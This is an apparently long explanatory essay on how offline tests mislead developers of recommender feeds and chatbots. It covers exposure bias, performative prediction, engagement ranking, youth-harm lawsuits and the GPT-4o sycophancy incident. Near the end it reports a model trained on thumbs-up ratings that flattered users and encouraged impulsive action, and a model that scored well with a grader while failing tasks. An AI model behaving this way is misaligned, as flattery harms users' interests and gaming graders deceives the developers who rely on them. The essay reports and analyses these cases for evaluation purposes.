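Suppose a service has three videos. If every user saw all three, 10% would click on A, 8% on B and 20% on C. The old system showed A and B to 1,000 users and never showed C, so the log contains 100 clicks on A, 80 on B and none on C. The developers score each of two new models by the share of logged clicks that went to its first choice.

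| | Model 1 (ranks C, A, B) | Model 2 (ranks A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of logged clicks on its first choice | 0% | 56% |
| Clicks if 1,000 users see its first choice | 200 | 100 |

Model 1 would get twice as many clicks, but it does worse on the test. A log of a million users would give the same percentages. Scoring the models only on the two videos that users saw would produce a tie, because both models rank A above B.

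Real logs are less extreme, but the old system still affects how many clicks an item gets, even among the items it showed. *Performative Power* (2022) cites a study of search advertising in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of about 21%.

Users also bias the data, because they mostly watch and rate films they expect to like. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, measured the effect with partly artificial data, in which they knew every user's rating of every film. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, with low ratings under-represented as in real data. They then compared two sets of predictions. The first wrongly gave five stars to some films that users would have given one star, and the second did so for the same number of films that users would have given four stars. Over all the ratings,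 the first set had an average error of 0.102 stars and the second 0.026. Over the revealed ratings, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so a held-out test would have favoured the first set, even though its error over all the ratings was about four times as large.

### Held-out rankings against fuller feedback

To find out how much this matters for real models, researchers need to know what users think of items they would not normally have seen. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) uses two datasets that contain some of this information.

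The first is MovieLens, with about 32 million film ratings from 200,948 people. For the reference, 51 active users also said how interested they were in films that several algorithms had recommended. The second, KuaiRec, comes from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. Its ordinary log covers 16.3% of the possible user-video pairs. Its reference covers 99.6% of the pairs for 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, because the app showed those users nearly all of those videos.

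Parajuli and colleagues trained 45 recommendation models, some in several ways, which gave 97 versions for MovieLens and 123 for KuaiRec. They ranked the versions with 27 held-out test designs, then ranked them again on the reference. The designs differed in which items a model had to sort, how long its list was and what counted as a success. The score was always NDCG, which gives more credit for good items near the top of the list.

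To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's tau. Take every pair of models and check whether both rankings put the same one ahead. Then, if there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The table shows the lowest and highest values across the 27 designs.

| What counted as a success in the reference | Top 10 items | Top 100 items |
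|---|---|---|
| MovieLens: user at least interested in the film | −0.02 to 0.12 | −0.05 to 0.29 |
| MovieLens: user very interested | 0.17 to 0.29 | 0.18 to 0.43 |
| KuaiRec: user watched at least 85% of the video | −0.46 to −0.17 | −0.49 to −0.24 |
| KuaiRec: user watched for at least twice its length | −0.55 to −0.19 | −0.59 to −0.21 |

The best result for short lists on MovieLens was 0.29, which means that the held-out test and the reference agreed on which model was better in about 65% of pairs. Random guessing would give 50%. For long lists, the best result was 0.43, or about 72% of pairs, and it came from having models rank all the films that a user hadn't seen. The best design for short lists used 1,000 films, drawn so that popular films were more likely to be included, but it scored only 0.18 for long lists. Developers who don't have a reference can't tell which design to trust.

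On KuaiRec, every design gave a negative correlation between the two rankings. Where the correlation was −0.59, the rankings agreed on the order of only about one pair of models in five, so a developer choosing between two models would usually have done better to pick the one that scored worse in the test.

The model that ranked first on the MovieLens reference for lists of ten films ranked 40th of 97 under the best-correlated held-out design, and no higher than 23rd under any design. It was one of the models that predict star ratings. In a held-out test, such a model's recommendation can count as correct only if the user went on to rate that film, and most people never come across most films. The test was still useful, since its top three models ranked third, fourth and fifth on the reference.

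Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate the reasons for the difference between the two collections. They suggest that treating viewing time as a rating may have hurt some models in the KuaiRec held-out test. They also had to split the KuaiRec log at random instead of by date, and it has far fewer users than MovieLens. The MovieLens agreement may be too high, because the way its reference was built favours popular films. The agreement is also based on only 51 people's interest in films that algorithms had already selected.

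The KuaiRec reference solves the exposure problem but still measures watch time, which may not be what users want from a feed. A very simple model that works from averages and gives everyone nearly the same ranking came third on it for lists of ten. The reference may therefore favor videos that almost anyone finishes, perhaps because they are short. So the negative results show that the two measurements conflict, but the reference is not necessarily the better guide to satisfaction.

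### Correcting the log with weights

If the developers know how likely the old system was to show each item, they can correct for exposure by giving more weight to clicks on rarely shown items. This is inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability that the old system showed the item. For n logged showings,

estimated clicks per showing = (1/n) × the sum of r_i × p_new(a_i | x_i) / p_old(a_i | x_i)

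Here x_i is the user, a_i is the item, and r_i is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. The two probabilities are the new and old systems' chances of showing that item to that user. The old probability cancels out on average, because an item the old system was a tenth as likely to show appears a tenth as often in the log, but each appearance gets ten times the weight.

Suppose the old system in the earlier example had shown C to a random 1% of 10,000 users and A to the rest. About 100 people would see C and about 20 would click. To estimate the click rate of a new system that always shows C, we give each of those clicks a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. The estimate is 20 × 100 / 10,000 = 20%, which is correct. By chance, though, the number of clicks could be 11 or 29, which would make the estimate 11% or 29%. If only one user in 10,000 had seen C, the weight would be 10,000, and the estimate would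 be 100% if that person clicked and 0% otherwise. If the old system could never show C, there would be no clicks on C to reweight.

Schnabel and colleagues got the right answers with this method in their film experiment, but they had set the probabilities themselves. With real data, developers often have to guess them. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) reports that researchers commonly assume the probabilities depend in a simple way on an item's popularity, and that choosing good values is still a major challenge.

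The weights can become very large when a system recommends lists. If a system fills ten slots in turn, and the new system is ten times as likely as the old one to make each choice, the weight for that list is 10^10. A single click could then outweigh millions of others.

The usual remedy is to cap the weights, but Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, show that this can work badly. They examined the weights from a real test at Criteo, an advertising company, where they wanted to detect improvements of about 1%. The cap had to be below 100 to keep the noise low enough, but above 10^23 to guarantee a small enough bias. A cap also discounts the recommendations that the new system makes much more often than the old one, which are the likely source of any improvement. Gilotte and colleagues reduced the problem by using similar cases that the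 cap leaves unchanged to estimate what it removes, but this works only if the cases really are similar.

More recent work mostly uses reweighting alongside live tests. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) applies the weights to data from an A/B test to make its result more precise. In *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025) found reweighted estimates reliable only when the goal matched the behaviour in the log. They propose an extra screening stage before the live test, in which a language model reads a user's history and judges which of two lists that user would prefer. They checked these judgments mainly against scores calculated from logged behaviour, so it is unclear how well they would predict live results.

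### Offline scores and live sales at OTTO

In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) compared held-out scores with live results at OTTO, a large German online shop. They trained one network with a setting that controls how much weight it gives to clicks versus orders. For two weeks in 2024, they randomly assigned users to five groups, each with a different value of this setting and about 5.3 million showings.

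The main held-out score, Recall@20, was the share of later clicks that went to one of the model's top 20 products. A 1% rise in Recall@20 was associated with about 0.9% more clicks per showing but 0.2% fewer purchases per click. A second score, order density, was the share of those predicted clicks that led to an order, and it predicted purchases per click. The two scores multiplied together predicted the number of units sold. A team using only Recall@20 would have correctly expected more clicks but missed the fall in purchases per click.

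This result supports held-out testing more than the MovieLens and KuaiRec results do, but the comparison was much easier. The 26.5 million showings came from only five settings of one network. Any other score that rose steadily as the network put more weight on clicks would also have predicted the results, so we can't conclude from the experiment that Recall@20 is the right score for comparing different kinds of model. Parajuli and colleagues compared many kinds of model and found weak or negative agreement. Held-out clicks are probably most useful for tuning a system that will keep showing people roughly what they see now.

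### When the model changes its users

Even a perfect correction for exposure would describe people as they were under the old system. A new model also changes what they watch, and perhaps what they come to like. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome that it predicts. Let θ stand for a model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the population of cases that exists once that model is in use. The error that matters is then

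PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with each case Z drawn from D(θ)

Here the population depends on which model the developers choose, unlike in the formula for true error at the start. A test set collected under an old model φ comes from D(φ), so however large it is, it can't represent the future users of every model the developers might release.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, point out that a company can therefore reduce its prediction error either by learning what people already do or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

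Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose odds shift towards the prediction. The same arithmetic applies to a feed. Suppose users watch 60% of recommended football clips when the model predicts 50%, and each extra percentage point in the prediction raises viewing by 0.3 points because the feed places the clips more prominently. A model trained on this original data predicts 60%, and viewing rises to 63%. Developers retrain it to predict 63%, and viewing rises to 63.9%. After more rounds, both figures settle at about 64.3%. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point, because retraining no longer changes the model.

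| Prediction | Viewing once the model is in use | Squared error on data from the stable point | Squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| 75% | 67.5% | 0.241 | 0.225 |

On data from the stable point, no prediction beats 64.3%. But a model that exaggerates people's interest in football would have a lower error in use, because it makes their behaviour more one-sided and so easier to predict. Developers who rely on the held-out test would therefore choose the worse model by their own measure, although users may be better off. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

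Retraining doesn't always settle down like this. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if people's behaviour responds weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss has a suitable bowl shape. Deep networks generally don't meet the second condition, so the proof doesn't guarantee that retraining them will settle down. An A/B test comes closer to measuring PR(θ) because the new model affects the people who use it, but the test has the biases described earlier.

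### Two simulated years of shopping

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated such a loop with purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music site Last.fm. Simulated users either took one of 20 recommendations or chose for themselves, and the researchers retrained the recommender every month for two years. They tested eight recommenders and varied how often users followed the recommendations.

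They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all products sell equally and close to 1 if a few products account for nearly all sales. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the coefficient for Amazon was 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. For three of the eight recommenders, the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled. The effects on Last.fm were much smaller, with overlap rising by at most about 15%.

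The usual accuracy scores did not predict this. On Amazon's held-out purchases, 9.5% of SpectralCF's top ten recommendations were correct, against 7.7% for ItemKNN, which recommends products similar to those a customer has already bought. Yet ItemKNN also increased sales of less popular products, while SpectralCF concentrated sales almost entirely on the most popular ones. Measuring coverage offline would have helped. Coverage is the share of the catalogue recommended to at least one customer, and at the start it was only 1.7% for SpectralCF and 61% for ItemKNN. The three recommenders that concentrated sales most sharply had the lowest coverage, all below 8%, while the other five covered at least 39%.

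Barlacchi and colleagues also found that each simulated user's purchases became less varied over time. That is weaker evidence against recommenders, because it happened regardless of how often users followed the recommendations. Simulated users who chose for themselves also tended to pick popular products and things they had bought before. Real customers, by contrast, may get bored, and real shops add new products.

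### Exploration and its limits

Platforms can weaken these loops through exploration, deliberately showing some items whose appeal is uncertain. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this at Google on a short-video platform with billions of users. An ordinary A/B test would have missed much of the benefit, because a video discovered by one group becomes available to the other. The researchers therefore split the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users saw only 5% of the videos.

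The exploration group had slots reserved for new and rarely watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for these slots and competed normally. Over the next three months, 48% more videos in this group than in the control group passed 10,000 further positive reactions, and 54% more passed 10 million. Exploration had therefore found videos that could succeed without reserved slots.

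To see whether users benefit from a larger choice, Su and colleagues removed a random part of the catalogue for some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further the more videos they removed and the longer the experiment ran. In a separate six-week test, a ranking system that gave uncertain videos more exposure increased the number of satisfied users. A model that predicts survey answers determined who counted as satisfied, so this measure is a proxy too. But the experiments are good evidence that a platform isn't limited to what it learned from its old recommendations.

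Exploration also improves held-out tests. If a platform shows randomly chosen items to a small share of users and records the probabilities, it gets a test set without exposure bias, and the weights for other clicks become less extreme. However, some people see worse recommendations as a result. Estimating a 10% click rate to within two percentage points takes about 860 random showings, so doing this separately for 10 million videos would take 8.6 billion. Models need far fewer showings because they can learn from similar videos, but estimates for unusual videos will stay poor.

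Random showings also measure only how people respond now, after years of using the current feed. To learn how they would behave after a year with a different feed, the platform has to run that feed for a year with enough users and creators for their habits to change.

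## Recommender systems: does engagement stand for what users want?

Even if a platform has overcome exposure bias and can predict exactly which posts each user will click on, reply to or watch, it still has to decide how much each action should count. Platforms rank posts mostly by engagement, on the assumption that people engage with what they want to see, but people also reply to posts because they are angry and watch things they later wish they had skipped.

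### How a feed turns predictions into a score

X, which was called Twitter until July 2023, publishes code for its "For You" feed. In August 2026 it added details of the core ranking system, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. For each candidate post, a neural network predicts how likely the user is to take each of about sixty actions. The program then calculates

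score = the sum of w_a × P(a | user, post) over all actions a

P is the predicted probability of action a, and w_a is the weight that X gives it. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that works through the code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for reporting the post. Each predicted second of viewing the post adds 0.004.

These weights multiply predictions about one user, so some people were wrong to conclude from the code that a single report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the score. After adding up the weighted predictions, the program adjusts the score further, for example by multiplying it by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author.

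The table applies three of the weights to two invented posts.

| | Post about the user's hobby | Insult to the user's political party |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 10% | 2% |
| Probability of a reply | 0.5% | 4% |
| Probability of a report | 0% | 0.01% |
| Score | 0.075 | 0.187 |

The insult ranks first because the user is likely to argue with it. It scores 0.14 even after the discount for an author the user doesn't follow. All six predictions may be exactly right, and a held-out test would then show no fault in the model. For the insult to score as low as the hobby post, the chance of a report would have to be about 1 in 1,700.

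Companies choose how much weight to give each kind of engagement, such as a like or a reply. They usually use A/B tests to help set these weights, and they change them often. Click logs don't contain the correct weights. According to Social Media Today, Twitter's 2023 formula gave a reply a weight of 13.5, and a reply that the post's author would then respond to a weight of 75.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argued in 2023 that the large weight on negative feedback is good because it lets users steer the feed away from what they don't want. This works for people who press "not interested", but the user in the example writes an angry reply instead, which the formula counts the same as a friendly one.

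### An audit of Twitter's feed

To find out whether this happens with real posts, researchers have to ask users what they want as well as record what they do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did both with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2025).

Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them, while hiding the posts from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the participant followed, then showed both sets in random order and asked about each post. Participants judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the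 other side and how the post made them feel about each side.

The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the answers about chronological posts.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the post | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
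| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political side | +0.08 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

If the answers followed bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random post from the algorithm would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. By the same conversion, users would prefer the algorithm's post about 52% of the time overall, and about 45% of the time when both posts were political.

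Engagement was of some use as a guide to what users wanted. Overall, they liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological ones, and the mismatch between engagement and stated preference was in political posts. But the gain in stated preference was tiny for a system with so much data on their behaviour. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. A company that judged the feed by time spent would have approved it without learning that users would rather not see many of the political posts it showed them.

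Because the chronological posts came from accounts that the participants had chosen to follow, those choices alone can't explain the differences. Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the posts' emotions and politics from the text, and found much the same pattern. However, the participants were younger than the Twitter users in a national survey and more often Democrats (56% against 43%). They also rated every post, whereas people scrolling at home skip most of them.

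A later study found a similar mismatch without asking people to rate individual posts. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in their feeds on the same scale. The For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. This makes it less likely that the Twitter result came from one month's posts or from the wording of one survey question.

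### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same posts, about twenty per participant. They gave a post 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The ten highest-scoring posts made up the new feed, with ties broken at random.

The new feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side, and most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Users' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

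This is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix feeds just by asking users what they want. A user may sincerely enjoy posts that insult political opponents, who aren't surveyed about those posts. Survey answers may have better construct validity than clicks as a measure of what the user wants, but they don't measure what is good for everybody else.

When two posts had the same number of points, the researchers picked the one without hostility to the other side instead of choosing at random. This small change greatly reduced such hostility without giving users more posts from their own side. The experiment may also understate what is possible, because it used only twenty posts per person, half of them chosen by Twitter for engagement. Many users might welcome polite posts from the other side if any were available.

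Results for political groups may not carry over to other groups. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. They found that ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group than ranking by stated preference did.

### Do ranked feeds make people more polarized?

A post can briefly make someone feel worse about the other party without changing what they think a month later. The largest experiments on lasting effects took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

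Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. The chronological feed was not clearly better, because it contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook it had less uncivil language.

This is strong evidence that switching off the algorithm for one person does not quickly make that person less polarized, but weaker evidence that ranking has no effect on politics. As Milli and colleagues point out, an algorithm can change which posts people write, and everyone in the experiment read posts by authors who were still writing for the ranked feed. Meta also made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, so the ranked feed in the experiment was not the usual one.

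Two more recent experiments on X did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures, and the extension moved them up or down. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

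*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine, but those who switched the algorithm off did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching it off. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the other party.

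These results are more compatible than they look. Piccardi and colleagues changed how much of one kind of post people saw, while the other two teams replaced the whole feed with one that also contained plenty of hostile posts. The asymmetry on X also suggests why the Facebook and Instagram experiments might have missed an effect. An A/B test that removes a feature can't always measure the effect of adding it. The participants in those experiments had used ranked feeds for years, so a chronological feed would still show them accounts that the algorithm had helped them find.

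George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments from a random group of users on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements (ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). A team that judged a ranking change by time spent or advertisements seen would have a reason to leave the toxic posts in.

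### What a jury decided about one young user

The worst accusations concern children and teenagers. The first case to reach a jury in Los Angeles was that of Kaley, a 20-year-old who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. In March 2026, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

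The jury had to decide whether two companies had been careless towards one person and whether that had contributed to her problems, not how many other teenagers the platforms harm or by how much. Her lawyers also concentrated on design features such as autoplay, because US law shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The verdict is therefore poor evidence about any particular ranking formula, since a chronological feed can have autoplay too.

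No second Los Angeles verdict has followed. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trials settled or dropped their claims. Another trial began in late October with two teenagers who said they had started using YouTube at about age 3. Meta settled with one during jury selection, and Snap, Snapchat's owner, settled with both on 2 November (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused*, 2026). The first school district chosen for a federal trial also settled, and the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, expects the next such trial in January 2027.

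In August, Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory. It settled with 29 of the states after a federal trial had opened. The states' lawyers had told the jury that Meta hid what it knew about harm to young people, while Meta defended its safety practices as "best-in-class", according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. The settlement did not resolve that dispute. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but that case was about privacy and hate speech, not whether feeds make teenagers ill.

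The August agreement requires Meta to set a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and let them choose a chronological feed without autoplay, as the privacy group EPIC explains. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that Meta still earns nearly all its money from advertising, which gives it a reason to hold young people's attention. The objection is fair about ranking, because teenagers who don't choose the chronological feed can still get a feed ranked by engagement.

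### What studies find about young users

EPIC says that the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research. The best-known example is a survey that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. Of the teenage girls who said they had body image problems, 32% said Instagram made those problems worse. Facebook, as Meta was then called, replied that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both statements rely on teenagers' own judgment of what caused their feelings, and there was no comparison group.

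Another internal project came closer to an experiment. According to a court filing unsealed in 2025, Meta found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project and says its method was flawed. Meta could be right, because people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better and so say they do. But Meta could have run a better study and published it.

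Outside researchers mostly find small average effects. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. The psychologist Candice Odgers, a prominent critic of the claim that social media caused the rise in teenage mental illness, argues that some teenagers may use it more because they are already troubled. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

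Experiments with adults avoid the problem of whether social media use or poor emotional state came first. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, paid people to leave one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook improved their emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

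A platform can seriously harm a minority of its users even if its average effect is small. Suppose that a platform worsens the mental health of 2% of teenagers by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. The average effect is 0.02 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 39,000 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Among 10 million teenage users, 200,000 would be badly affected. Nobody has shown that the harm is distributed like this, but studies of averages can't rule it out.

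The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks social media caused much of the rise in mental illness, adds that a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay. If so, experiments on individuals would understate the benefit of everyone leaving. A/B tests have the same problem when users affect one another, and settling the question would take an experiment on whole schools or towns. Even that experiment would only compare using social media with not using it. To learn whether ranking by engagement causes the harm, researchers would have to randomly assign young users to different ranking formulas and record their health.

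### Feeds ranked by surveys or long-term use

Platforms can add survey answers to the ranking formula. Few users answer surveys, so developers train a model to predict how the others would answer, then add that prediction to the formula with its own weight. In the example of the two posts, suppose the user has a 70% chance of calling the hobby post worthwhile and a 20% chance of calling the insult worthwhile. Any weight above about 0.22 on that prediction puts the hobby post first.

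For years, YouTube has asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict the ratings.

In 2020, Facebook tested a change to its feed based on a survey that asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Posts with a large reach were more often rated bad. According to a *New York Times* report that November, developers trained a model to predict these answers and moved the "bad" posts down the feed. Users saw fewer of them but also opened Facebook less often. The company then chose a weaker version that did not reduce visits. It still used visits to decide what to release, although the survey had given it a better measure of quality.

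The conflict may be smaller over longer periods. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports strong evidence from industry and academic experts that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back, but also that platforms can retain more of them by adding survey answers and other signs of quality. A company that looks only at the first two weeks of an A/B test may therefore reject a change that would benefit both its users and its business.

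They also found that ranking changes seldom affect well-being, satisfaction or polarization enough for ordinary experiments to detect. The effects may be small, or companies may not test these outcomes with large and long enough experiments. Platforms can measure clicks from millions of users, but far fewer users answer surveys about how they feel.

Long-term retention is a better target than short-term clicks because people tend to leave a product that keeps annoying them. But retention is still a record of behaviour. The teenagers in the Los Angeles cases said they had used the platforms compulsively for years, and if retention were used to measure satisfaction, they would have ranked among the most satisfied users.

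## Conversational bots: do graded answers predict real conversations?

Chatbot developers can pay people to read and grade replies, and users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. That is better information than recommender system developers get, since they have to infer from clicks and watch time whether people liked a post. But a chatbot grader usually sees one reply to a clear and complete question, while real users leave things out, keep a conversation going for hours and sometimes like bad advice.

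### What graders reward

When another language model grades a bot's open-ended replies, the score depends on what the developers ask it to judge. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) compared two ways of grading the same conversations. A simulated user began with a vague request, such as asking when a big game was, then answered the bot's questions and finally made two more requests. Nine models each handled 2,620 of these conversations, using online tools to look things up. A language model scored each conversation for qualities such as consistency, relevance and efficiency, and separately judged whether the user had got what they asked for.

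Across nine models, the correlation between the rankings by quality score and by success rate was only 0.23, though an estimate from so few models is imprecise. GPT-5.4-mini had the best quality score but the second-lowest success rate, 56.3%, so a developer who chose a model by quality score would have picked one of the worst at the actual task. The model made few tool calls and wrote coherent answers, which raised its quality score even when the answers didn't meet the request.

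Scoring requests one at a time also overstates how well the models handle whole conversations. The best of the nine, Claude Opus 4.8, met 69.6% of requests but met all three in only 39.8% of conversations. If its successes had been independent, the second figure would have been 0.696³, or about 34%, so its failures clustered slightly in the harder conversations. All nine models did worse on follow-ups than on first requests. Part of that drop may come from the grader, which couldn't see tool results from earlier in the conversation and so might have rejected some correct answers.

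### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of a chatbot that passed its tests and then behaved badly in use. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four checks the company made on the update. Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. In a small A/B test, users who got the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked with the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

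OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The update's metrics were good but a few testers were uneasy about it, and managers decided to release it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

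The update made the model sycophantic partly because it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals rate them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like the highly rated ones. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

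For example, a user might ask about putting their savings into a weak business idea, and the model could give an honest or a flattering reply.

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main reward signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Share of users who would press thumbs-up | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total if thumbs get 25% of the weight | 0.725 | 0.60 |
| Total if thumbs get 50% of the weight | 0.65 | 0.70 |

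Training favours the honest reply until thumbs ratings get about 43% of the weight. Two changes that each moved 25% of the weight away from the main signal would therefore be harmless separately, but together they would teach the model to flatter. In its early assessment, OpenAI similarly said that each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but that the combination may have made the model flatter users.

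The A/B test was a poor check on this because it also counted thumbs-up ratings, along with users' preferences between pairs of replies and how much they used the product. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them.

This case partly supports each of the four views. The harm came from treating approval as a measure of help, which fits the view that tests measure the wrong thing. But developers can test for sycophancy, and OpenAI has since added such a test to its release process, as people who favour broader held-out tests would recommend. Real use revealed the problem within days, although only after the update had reached everyone. A hazard analysis could have turned the staff's earlier worries about sycophancy into a requirement for release.

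OpenAI also said it would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to add an early testing phase for volunteers. These changes would have helped in April 2025 only if managers had acted on a vague feeling that something was wrong. OpenAI's first statement had promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a thumbs-up, and, as with feeds, people may keep returning to something that is bad for them.

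### When people use a model that knows the answer

People can also get poor results from a model that has the right information. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford tested this in a randomised trial with nearly 1,300 online participants, described in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Doctors wrote medical scenarios for the trial, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to an emergency department.

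Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified the condition 95% of the time and the right next step 56% of the time when researchers gave them whole scenarios. Participants who used the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right step about 44% of the time. The control group, most of whom used a search engine, identified the condition more than 40% of the time.

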